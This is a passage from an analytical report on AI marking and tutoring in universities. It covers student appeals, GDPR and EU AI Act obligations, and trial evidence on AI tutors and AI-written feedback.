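The students did not trust the tool even though they could appeal. In an end-of-course survey of 49 of them, none expressed confidence in its fairness, and 43 opposed its continued use. The American students studied by Orgill and colleagues, who could take mistakes to the course staff, were much more accepting. The two courses differed in many other ways, so the comparison only weakly suggests that students want a person to hear their appeals.

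### Asking the model to mark the essay again

A university could also respond to an appeal by running the essay through the same model again, without including the student's objection. A consistent model will give about 64 again and repeat whatever mistake it made the first time. A different company's model is only a slightly better check, because models tend to make the same mistakes. If the developer has updated the model in the meantime, the mark may change for reasons unrelated to the appeal, and the other 119 students will still have marks from the old version.

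If marks vary between runs, students can gain by appealing repeatedly. Suppose any one run has a 16 per cent chance of putting an essay over the first-class boundary. If the university keeps the highest mark, the chance that the same essay gets a first at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − 0.84ⁿ, which is 29 per cent for two runs, 41 per cent for three and 58 per cent for five. A classmate with an equally good essay who accepts the first mark doesn't get these extra chances.

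The university could rule that the new mark stands even if it is lower. This would deter some students from appealing, including some with good cases, and would still leave marks slightly too high overall, because students whose first mark was unluckily low would tend to gain by appealing and those with a luckily high mark would have no reason to appeal. It would be fairer to have the AI mark every student's work several times and average the results before releasing any marks, and then give anyone with grounds for appeal one fresh marking by a person.

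### Appeals written with AI

Students can also use AI to write the appeal. In *What happens when AI writes the appeal*, Boymal (2025), who teaches at RMIT University in Australia, describes a polite email to a colleague in which a student defended their work in great detail on every criterion in the rubric. Boymal suspected that AI had helped. One email doesn't show that this is common, but such letters now take very little effort to produce.

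Boymal fears that universities will respond by using AI to evaluate the appeals, and recommends reminding staff that they can stand by their judgment when they receive a polished argument. This is good advice for a lecturer who has read the essay, but one who approved the model's mark without reading it has not made a judgment to stand by. Boymal also suggests asking students to explain what they learned, not just why they disagree. That might suit an ordinary request for more feedback, but a student whose essay deserved a first should not have to explain what they learned to get the right mark.

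AI can make appeals fairer by helping students who don't know how to write a formal complaint. But a model can write a fluent defence of almost any essay, so a well-written appeal is weak evidence that the essay is good. A reviewer should therefore read the essay and decide on a mark before checking the appeal's claims against the text.

Appeals take staff time, and a university that adopted AI marking to save time may not have allowed for them. On the history module, having a model mark first and giving reviewers ten minutes per essay saved 30 hours. If 40 of the 120 students appealed and a historian spent 25 minutes on each of their essays, the appeals would take nearly 17 of those hours.

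## What data protection law and the EU AI Act require

A student whose complaint fails because it concerns academic judgment may still have rights under data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018, and the UK kept its own version after leaving. The EU's AI Act, which has been taking effect in stages since February 2025, regulates AI systems according to their purpose. The GDPR's strongest protection applies only when no person plays a real part in a decision, but the AI Act's rules on marking apply even if a lecturer approves every mark.

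### The word "solely" in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this as a ban, so it applies even if a student doesn't invoke the right. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When relying on a contract or consent, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

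Universities would struggle to use these exceptions for marking. AI marking is hardly necessary for a contract that lecturers have always fulfilled without it. Consent has to be freely given, and a student who would lose their degree by refusing can hardly give it freely. An opt-out like the University of Melbourne's would come closer to free consent.

The decision must also be significant. European data protection regulators, in guidelines they revised in 2018, gave university admission as an example. An essay mark is less clear-cut. If the history essay gets 64 instead of 74, the module mark falls by 5. The module carries 20 of the year's 120 credits, so the year's average falls by

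5 × 20 ÷ 120 = 0.83 marks.

If the second year counts for a third of the degree, the final average falls by less than 0.3 marks, which changes the degree class only if the student is near a boundary. But a tool that marked all the student's work ten marks too low would lower the degree by a whole class. Article 22 applies to individual decisions, so it is poorly suited to harm that builds up over many small ones.

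The greater weakness is the word "solely", because a lecturer's approval may take a mark outside Article 22. The regulators' guidelines do not accept token approval. They require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. A lecturer who clicks "approve" without opening the essay does not meet that standard. Skimming the essay for ten minutes and accepting the model's mark might be enough, although experiments on human review suggest that the lecturer would miss many errors. The GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply, so the university should be able to show what its reviewers do.

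### An exam script, a credit score and a phone contract

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed a professional exam and asked to see his script. In *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's written answers are personal data, because they reflect the candidate's knowledge and thinking. The examiner's comments are also personal data, because they express an opinion of the candidate's performance.

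The same reasoning should cover the mark of 64 that a model proposed for the history essay and the rationale it gave. The student could ask for copies, and these might provide the evidence of AI use that the MBA student in the OIA case lacked. The request can succeed only if the university or its vendor still has the records, and it would not obviously cover the rubric or the general instructions in the prompt. UK law exempts exam answers from such requests, but not examiners' comments.

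Nowak's case also tested the right to have inaccurate data corrected. Candidates cannot use it to correct wrong answers. The court's examples of inaccuracy included mixed-up scripts and comments that do not accurately record the examiner's evaluation. If a lecturer releases the comment "neglects taxation" under their own name without reading the essay, the student could argue that the comment is inaccurate because it records no evaluation by that lecturer. This argument is an untested extension of the ruling, and even if it succeeded, the correction might change only the record of who assessed the essay and leave the mark at 64.

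*SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) bears more directly on marks that a person approves. A bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain a decision it had not made.

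By analogy, the model's mark of 64 could count as the decision and the lecturer's click as a formality. If lecturers released 117 of 120 proposed marks unchanged, a student could argue that they had drawn strongly on the model. The university could reply that they had read every essay and agreed, and no one could tell from the figure alone who was right. The cases also differ in an important way, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, while the lecturer works for the university that chose the tool and has to answer for the mark. The ruling is a good reason to examine more than formal approval, but it does not establish that every AI mark a lecturer accepts is an automated decision.

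*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) was about what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The customer has to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. It might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

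A model's rationale may fail this test, because it can leave out what lowered the mark. The plain-English rewrite described earlier would come closer to what the court suggested by showing, for example, that the same argument in plainer words would have got 60. To give such explanations, a university would have to test its marking tool, with the vendor's help if the prompt is hidden.

### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

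The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. A decision is now "based solely on automated processing" if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate aspects of a person. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

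The new wording makes a token approval harder to defend, but the reform also relaxed the rules. UK organisations can now let software alone make most significant decisions, as long as they tell the person about the decision, consider their objections, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. A UK university could therefore let AI set marks without breaking this part of the law, provided someone was available to reconsider them.

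Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions. An essay on the English Civil War is unlikely to reveal any, but a nursing student's reflective essay might describe the student's own depression. A university that used one tool for both essays could need a different legal basis for each.

*Nowak* predates the UK's departure from the EU's legal system and remains part of UK case law. British courts may consider the two later rulings but don't have to follow them. In the EU, proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case.

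### Which marking and tutoring tools are high-risk

The AI Act's heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. The Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III, which includes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes at all levels of education. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so a vendor cannot avoid the high-risk class just by requiring a lecturer to approve each mark.

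The Act exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already finished. The exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people. The draft applies these rules to several tools that universities might use:

| Tool | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes marks for work that counts towards a final result | High-risk | It affects summative assessment |
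| Writes progress reports that teachers use when deciding final grades | High-risk | Its feedback affects summative assessment |
| Gives feedback or adapts exercises without affecting marks | Not high-risk | It only supports learning |
| Averages marks that have already been awarded | Exempt | It performs a narrow procedural task |
| Checks a lecturer's exam paper for unclear wording | Exempt | It improves finished human work |
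| Flags unusual patterns in a lecturer's past marking | Exempt | It finds deviations for a person to review |

The exemption for checking past marking may not cover a model that acts as a second marker. The European Commission would allow a tool to compare a decision with earlier ones, but not to infer criteria from those decisions and propose a new assessment. A model that reads the history essay and proposes 64 when the lecturer gave 74 has made a new assessment. So the safest of the four marking designs described earlier, in which a person marks and AI flags disagreements, could still be high-risk. Vendors also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts, because the Commission would assess the parts as a single system if they work together to influence a mark.

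A lecturer who pastes an essay into a general-purpose chatbot for marking could leave the university with legal duties that normally fall on the vendor. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Normally the vendor is the provider and the university is the deployer. The European Commission would treat a chatbot as high-risk if its developer markets it for almost any purpose without consistently excluding high-risk uses. If the developer clearly excludes marking and the university uses the chatbot for it anyway, the university may take on the provider's duties. A university that builds its own marking tool may also be a provider, under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act.

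The draft guidelines' treatment of tutoring is open to challenge. Annex III covers the evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". An adaptive tutor that tests a student and chooses the next exercise seems to do that, yet the Commission would classify only systems that contribute to summative assessment as high-risk. This sensibly keeps ordinary practice software out of the high-risk class, but it has little basis in the wording of the law. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company.

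### Records, oversight and explanations

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for a student who wants to challenge a mark. If a tool marks an essay in December and the exam board meets in late June, the university could lawfully have deleted the logs before the mark became final. The Act also does not explicitly require a marking tool's logs to contain the prompt, the proposed mark or the lecturer's changes, which are the records a student would most want.

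Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it, and give deployers information about its accuracy and limitations. Overseers need to understand its weaknesses, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and be able to override it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority, and must tell students that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. Universities that are public bodies, or that provide public services, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

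These duties would improve much of current practice, but they do not expressly require a person to read every essay. A university might claim that trained staff provide enough oversight by monitoring the tool and reviewing a sample. In the history module, that could leave most of the 120 essays unread by staff.

**Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". A student could rely on the right to education in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but would still have to show that the mark had a significant effect.

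Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that are not solely automated, such as a mark of 64 that a model proposed and a lecturer approved. A good explanation would include the model's role in proposing the mark, what the lecturer then did, and which strengths and weaknesses placed the essay in the upper-second band. Giving this explanation would not oblige the university to change the mark.

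### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including education. One reason given in the law is the slow preparation of technical standards. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

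It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The amended timetable postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, an online copy of the text. But the rule that makes a marking tool high-risk is in the postponed part. The better reading is that students cannot use Article 86 against a marking tool until December 2027, because no such tool is legally high-risk before then. A student could argue that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", which already exists. Until a court decides, a university would be unwise to promise students this right or assume they don't have it.

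Existing tools may be exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) takes this date to be 2 December 2027. If a vendor has lawfully supplied one copy before then, it can keep supplying the same type and model. A tool launched in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Because Article 111 limits the application of the whole Act, students marked by such a tool may also have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

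Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This deadline probably applies to tools built for state universities in some countries, but the status of universities varies across the EU.

Vendors of AI marking tools may struggle to keep this grace period, because they often replace the underlying model. A recital in the original Act equates a significant design change with a "substantial modification". The Act defines that term partly by reference to the system's initial conformity assessment, a check that it meets the high-risk requirements, but an older marking tool may never have had this assessment. Even so, replacing the model seems to be a significant change if the new one gives noticeably different marks to the same essays.

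### An AI mark, an approved mark and a comment on a draft

The table shows how the rules would probably apply if the history student were at an EU university after December 2027 and the grace period did not cover the tool. It compares a mark that AI sets alone, a mark that a lecturer approves, and comments on a draft that does not count. The UK column shows the current position at a British university.

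| Case | EU GDPR | UK GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sets the mark alone | Banned without an exception, if the mark is significant enough | Usually allowed with safeguards, including human intervention | High-risk |
| AI proposes the mark and a lecturer approves it | Article 22 applies if the review is a formality, and perhaps if the lecturer draws strongly on the proposal | Automated-decision safeguards apply if the lecturer's involvement is not meaningful | High-risk, however careful the lecturer is |
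| AI comments on a draft | Article 22 is unlikely to apply, but the student can request the comments | The same | Not high-risk under the draft guidelines |

Under data protection law, a British university has to offer human intervention if AI openly sets a student's mark. If a lecturer spends ten minutes on the essay and approves the AI's mark, the university can say that the student has already had human intervention. The student then has to dispute the quality of a review they did not see. The EU AI Act avoids this problem because its classification of the tool does not depend on whether a lecturer approves the mark. British universities are mostly outside the Act's reach, but it can cover a deployer outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. A British university with a distance-learning student in Paris may therefore not be exempt.

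Comments on a draft can also become part of a high-risk use if a lecturer later consults the model's report when deciding the final mark, because the tool has then contributed to summative assessment. To keep a feedback tool out of the high-risk class, a university would have to keep its reports away from markers, or at least ensure that the reports do not influence marks.

Some rules apply to feedback and tutoring tools even when they are not high-risk. Since August 2026, providers have had to design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft explains. A tutoring chatbot falls under this rule, but a lecturer who copies a model's comments into an email probably does not. The Act also bans systems that infer students' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. An AI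 tutor that used a webcam to detect frustration would normally be illegal.

### Explaining the logic of a mark for quality

Article 22 and the right to an explanation work well for an automatic late penalty. If software deducts ten marks for lateness and the student drops a degree class, the university can explain the logic in one sentence. The AI Act does not cover this software, because a program that only applies rules people wrote is not an AI system under its definition. The exclusion makes sense in a law aimed at the risks of AI, but rules can still treat students unfairly, as the 2020 A-level results showed.

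To explain the logic accurately, the university might show that the tool would have given 60 to a plainer version of the essay and 66 to a longer one. That would satisfy much of what the court asked for in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and would help the student to allege bias. But it would not answer the student's main question, whether the essay deserved 64, which depends on how good its argument is. Article 86 could come closer to answering that if courts read "the main elements of the decision" to include academic reasons as well as a description of the process. However, unless courts or regulators insist on reasons specific to the essay, a university could comply with a few general sentences about the rubric.

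The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, which raises a similar difficulty. A university can only compare the model's marks with those of human markers, who often disagree. Nothing that happens later reveals an essay's true mark, whereas a credit agency can eventually check whether borrowers repaid their loans.

The right to human intervention suits marking better than the rights to correction or to an explanation of the logic behind a decision, because a person can read the essay and judge it again. But neither version of the GDPR requires that person to be an expert in the subject, read the whole essay, or decide on a mark before seeing the model's. The EU regulators' guidelines require the reviewer to be competent and to consider all the relevant data, which for an essay should mean that a subject expert reads the full text. A university could write these conditions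 into its own rules now, and offer the same review to students whose marks a lecturer has already approved.

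## Feedback and tutoring, where there is no decision to appeal

An AI comment on a draft does not change a student's record, and the strictest rules of the EU AI Act will probably not cover it unless a marker relies on it later. It can still mislead the student. Students receive marks on a known date, so they know when there is something to question, but a student who learns something false during a tutoring conversation usually does not realise it.

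### A student, a lift and some bathroom scales

Suppose a physics student is working at midnight on a problem about a 60 kg woman standing on bathroom scales in a lift. The lift is rising and gaining speed at 2 m/s², and the student has to work out how hard the scales push up on her. The student multiplies 60 by 9.8, the acceleration due to gravity, and asks the course's AI tutor whether 588 newtons is right. The correct answer is 60 × (9.8 + 2) = 708 newtons, because the scales have to support her weight and also speed her up.

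The tutor has to judge what the student has misunderstood. The student may have overlooked the acceleration, or may believe that scales always push with a force equal to a person's weight. An answer of 588 fits either explanation, and the tutor treats it as an oversight. It then chooses to hint rather than explain, pointing out that the lift is gaining speed and asking how that affects the force. The student answers 708. The tutor must now judge whether the student is ready to move on. It confirms the answer and offers a problem about friction.

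All three choices were reasonable, but the student now thinks that a rising lift always adds to the force. In the exam the lift is rising but losing speed at 2 m/s², and the student answers 708 again instead of 60 × (9.8 − 2) = 468. One more question that night would have exposed the mistake. The student has no grounds for appeal, because the exam mark is correct, and anyone who checked the tutor's conversation for factual errors would find none.

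A human tutor could easily do the same, though one who had taught the student all term might know better. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) found in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* that Harvard students learned more from an AI physics tutor than in a class. But Kestin told KQED that AI at the time was poor at anything that required knowing a lot about a person, such as what a student had already learned in class.

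An AI tutor that gives answers may spare students the thinking, but students may stop using one that withholds them. In a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online-lesson provider Khan Academy, coached pupils without giving answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports gains of only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. According to a summary on EdWorkingPapers, pupils largely stopped using the tutor when it withheld answers. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, had called AI tutoring the biggest positive transformation education had ever seen. By April 2026 he was describing it as a non-event for many students, according to *Do AI course tutors scaffold learning or smooth away the struggle?* (Cardoso-Silva, 2026).

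### Tutoring software with a written model of the subject

Older tutoring software also diagnosed mistakes, gave hints and decided when to move on, but its developers specified in advance how it would do this. For cognitive tutors, a family of programs from Carnegie Mellon University, developers wrote rules for each step of a correct solution and others for common mistakes, each with its own message. For the lift, if the student left out the acceleration, a rule might make the program ask whether the lift is changing speed.

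A formula decided when to move on. In *Knowledge Tracing* (1994), Albert Corbett and John Anderson had the software estimate the probability that a student had mastered a skill, and update it after every answer. Say the estimate starts at 0.4. A student who has the skill still slips 10 per cent of the time, and one who lacks it guesses correctly 20 per cent of the time. After a right answer, the estimate becomes

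(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75.

If a student who lacked the skill also has a 20 per cent chance of learning it from the problem, the estimate rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80. A second right answer raises it to 0.96 by the same steps. Corbett and Anderson set the threshold for mastery at 0.95, so the student moves on.

The physics student would have fooled this software too, by correctly answering two problems about lifts that gain speed on the way up. But a lecturer could find the cause in the list of problems, add a problem about a lift that slows down, and be certain that every later student would have to answer it. Adding an instruction to a generative tutor's prompt gives no such certainty. An instructor interviewed for *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) changed a prompt several times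 and still could not stop the AI from answering questions meant for class discussion.

The written model covered only what its developers had foreseen, which was a serious weakness. Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* describes how rule-based tutors picked from scripted responses and struggled with questions outside their set pathways. A generative tutor can at least attempt whatever a student asks.

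Developers can also combine the two, using a language model for the conversation and a more structured system to order the problems. The Hechinger Report describes a trial in which close to 800 Taiwanese high-school students learned Python with the same AI tutor. Half worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard, while the system kept adjusting the difficulty for the rest based on their performance. AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* reports that the second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten exam.

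*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that required students to give three correct answers in a row before moving on. More students reached three in a row, but the rule alone did not improve their results on a later test. The most encouraging later results came when students followed the rule with AI help, although these were only marginally significant.

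### Comments that miss the misunderstanding

Written feedback depends on the same kind of diagnosis, but the AI comments in an October 2026 study seldom offered one. In that study, *Beyond Score Accuracy*, Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) analysed 3,041 answers to 50 computing questions at the Universidad Francisco de Vitoria in Spain. A human instructor and three language models had each commented on every answer. The models worked from the question and an ideal answer.

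| Share of comments that contained | Instructor | The three models |
|---|---|---|
| A misconception, all answers | 15% | 5–7% |
| A misconception, answers marked 0 to 2 out of 10 | 32% | 5–7% |
| Praise, answers marked 0 to 2 | 23% | 47–57% |
| A suggestion for improvement, answers marked 0 to 2 | 3% | 60–77% |

The models mostly listed what an answer had left out. This helps a student who forgot something, but a student who believes something false may add the missing points and keep the false belief. The models' tone also stayed positive for the weakest answers, while the instructor's became slightly negative. The models' scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology were highly correlated (0.82 to 0.99), so a student could learn little from comparing them.

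These percentages need careful interpretation. Zhao and colleagues identified diagnoses of misconceptions by searching the comments for wording such as "incorrect" or "confus", which can miss diagnoses worded differently and doesn't measure whether a diagnosis was right. The instructor's comments were also about twice as long as the models'. The models were cheap ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with no reported instruction to look for misconceptions. Current models with a better prompt may do far better. The instructor did not set a high standard for advice either, since students who scored 1 out of 10 almost never got a suggestion.

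Teaching assistants at Princeton University found AI comments most useful for work with major errors. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question in a computing course. Graduate assistants, undergraduate assistants and OpenAI's o3-mini marked the answers. When rating the quality of the solutions, the graduate assistants chose the same rubric item as the undergraduates 87 per cent of the time and as the model 67 per cent of the time. On the last part, which depended on the earlier ones, they matched the undergraduates 93 per cent of the time and the model 33 per cent. The model often found real mistakes but judged them too harshly. It also penalised students for skipping steps that the course let them skip and for solving the problem differently from the instructor.

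Thirteen other assistants then ranked the comments without knowing who had written them. They ranked the model's comment first in 28 of the 81 cases where both human groups had commented, more often than any other option, but last in 23. They valued its detail on badly flawed proofs and found it long-winded on good ones. Where neither group had thought a comment necessary, the assistants slightly preferred to write their own.

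Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that designers should treat marking and feedback as separate tasks, because a human assistant can shorten or delete a draft comment. That makes sense when an assistant reviews the comments, but a student using the same model alone might spend an evening adding steps the course doesn't require. The study also measured what assistants preferred rather than what students learned.

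### Different comments for different students

Students tell a tutor things about themselves that they would not put in an essay. One might mention being the first in the family to go to university, or writing in a second language. A tutor could reasonably respond with plainer explanations, but should not expect less of the student.

There is little evidence on whether AI feedback changes in this way. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu, Xing, Jiao and Li, which found that the tone of AI replies in online course discussions varied with demographic attributes. A difference in tone may be harmless, and it doesn't show that anyone got worse advice.

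Human feedback can vary with the student's perceived race. In *Feedback to Minorities* (1998), the psychologist Kent Harber had white American undergraduates comment on poorly written essays, and they were more lenient about the content when they thought the writer was black. A student who receives such feedback gets pleasant comments, fewer reasons to revise, and nothing to complain about.

A university could check its own tool with a small test. Staff would submit 50 drafts several times each, with and without a sentence about the student. Lecturers who cannot see that sentence would then count the substantive criticisms in the feedback. If the same drafts received four criticisms without the sentence and two with it, the tool would be holding some students to a lower standard. No student could discover this alone, because each sees only one version of the feedback.

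### Feedback as recognition

Even a perfect diagnosis may lack something if no person made it. Corbin, Tai and Flenady (2025), in *Understanding the place and value of GenAI feedback*, call feedback "recognitive" when it passes between people who can in principle recognise each other as agents, and "extra-recognitive" when its source cannot recognise anyone. A model's comment on the history essay would be extra-recognitive even if it matched a lecturer's word for word.

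The argument draws on the philosophers Robert Brandom and Axel Honneth. To become competent historians, students need recognition from people who already have that standing, not just their own belief that they are competent. A lecturer's standing as an expert also depends partly on recognition from students. Both therefore risk losing standing when a lecturer comments on an essay, because the lecturer may find the argument weak and the student may find the comment careless. Trust, on this account, means letting someone hold you to a commitment while knowing that they are fallible and that you can hold them to theirs. A model has no standing to lose, and when it congratulates a student on working hard, nobody who knows what hard work is like has noticed the effort.

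One objection is that the definition classifies feedback by who gave it, regardless of its quality. A lecturer who puts ticks beside the paragraphs and writes nothing still gives recognitive feedback. Corbin and colleagues accept this, but call the ticks a defective instance because the lecturer owed the student more. That explains well why the student has a grievance, but it doesn't show that the ticks improve the student's next essay more than a careful comment from a model would. Readers in the Cambridge-led study could hardly tell a model's comments from a lecturer's.

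Corbin and colleagues also claim that AI feedback cannot fully match the educational benefit of human feedback, which experiments can test. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, and found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. Recognition therefore seems unnecessary for short-term progress on a standardised test. But students preparing for a test with a stranger get little recognition anyway, and the experiment did not test whether a student whom no lecturer notices will persist through a three-year degree.

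Copeland worries about a different loss, that AI-drafted comments deprive students of their lecturer's expertise. Better models could make up for that loss, but Corbin and colleagues' objection would remain even if a model's advice were always right.

The lack of recognition can also be useful. Corbin and colleagues suggest using AI as a "sandbox", where students can try out half-formed ideas without anyone thinking less of them. The physics student, for example, might never have shown the 588 to a lecturer.

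### The Maryland trial

The University of Maryland built an AI tutor for its courses and could have released it to all 40,000 students, but its provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked for a study first (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The tutor used GPT-4o and course materials that each instructor selected. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the tutor with 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates in autumn 2025. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose 15 to have the tutor in their classes.

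Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access, or 3.7 marks if the standard deviation is 10. Across all the courses, the loss was 0.29 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. In the same-course comparison, recorded participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions was 0.90 standard deviations lower. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students.

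About 74 per cent of students' requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7 per cent were for feedback on their own work. Instructors could switch on a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two had it on at the end of term.

These results would be alarming if the tutor's answers had caused them, but they probably did not. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement*, points out that only about 15 per cent of students with access ever used the tutor, and about 40 per cent of those had a single session. If the users had borne the whole loss, each would have lost on average

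0.37 ÷ 0.15 = 2.5 standard deviations,

or 25 marks, from a tool that many of them opened once.

The loss may have been indirect. Students might have taken an official AI tutor as a sign that relying on any AI was acceptable, or instructors might have taught differently because the tutor was available. The pseudonymous commentator L O L G O P (2026), in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, reports that grades fell even among students who never used the tutor. Chance could also explain the loss. Final grades depend on the instructor's own marking, and with only 30 instructors, a few strict markers in one group could shift the result.

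Bartanen thinks the low usage alone could justify dismissing the findings. That goes slightly too far, because Maryland wanted to know what would happen if it released the tutor, and a loss would matter even if it were indirect. But the trial provides very little evidence about what students learn from talking to an AI tutor.

### A trial that found gains

Li and colleagues ran a larger trial, with about 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Each instructor designed an AI tool for their own class. Some built tutors that set practice questions, and others built simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers then randomly assigned classes to use their tools at once or wait at least a term, and compared both groups with their results from earlier years.

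Scores on invigilated exams rose by 0.26 standard deviations in an analysis of class averages (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.51) and by 0.32 in an analysis of individual students (0.06 to 0.59). Invigilated exams are a better measure of learning than final grades, which may include coursework that students did with AI. However, both intervals come close to zero. The researchers also dropped ten sets of class results because students could have used AI in the exams, which was sensible but not in their original plan.

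Li and colleagues attribute their result partly to the freedom they gave instructors, in contrast to trials that impose one tool on everybody. But Maryland's instructors also had some freedom, since they chose the course materials and could change the tutor's mode. Li and colleagues' instructors had volunteered with a plan and received regular training and technical help, so the contrast is partly in support and enthusiasm. The trials also differed in subjects and outcome measures. *Interact More, Learn More?*, a smaller trial of a course tutor in introductory marketing, found no significant effect. A university can't assume that another university's result, good or bad, will hold for its own tutor.

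### Who would have noticed, and who answers

Maryland's tutor had already run in a few dozen classes in the year before the trial, according to the University of Maryland's *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support*. If it lowered marks by 3.7 there, nobody could have noticed, because each student would have seen a slightly disappointing result and each lecturer an ordinary class. Student surveys might not have helped, since in the trial by Li and colleagues exam scores rose without any detectable change in course evaluations.

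One identifiable person, Rice, has answered for Maryland's decision to release the tutor. Rice, who also co-authored the study, told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that the findings were unclear, and the university is holding off on wider release. No one can answer to individual students in the same way, because a difference between group averages doesn't show which students lost marks.

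Responsibility for an AI tutor's advice is easier to assign before students use the tool. In the trial by Li and colleagues, instructors had to test their AI carefully before releasing it. One instructor found the answers too inaccurate, had no time to improve them, and did not release the tool. That instructor had a duty to check the tool, enough subject knowledge to do so, and the authority to withhold it. A university could ensure that every module leader has all three, and make a senior officer responsible for tools it releases to everyone.

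### Checking many small judgments

Since nobody can review every hint, a university has to combine checks that find different problems.

| Check | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Saved conversations | What the tutor wrote to a particular student | Anything nobody goes looking for |
| Teachers reading a sample | Poor hints that recur | Rare mistakes |
| Outcome monitoring | Lower results across many classes | Which advice did the damage |
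| Reports from students | Advice that contradicts the lectures | Mistakes that students believe |

Saved conversations make the other checks more useful. After the exam, the physics lecturer could search them for the lift problem and find that 30 students had received the same hint and no follow-up question. Four of the 25 instructors whom Li and colleagues interviewed mentioned using chat logs to see where students struggled. But a student who knows that the lecturer reads the conversations may stop asking the naive questions that the sandbox is meant to allow. The university could remove names from the conversations before lecturers read them, keep the conversations away from markers, and link one to a student only when that student asks.

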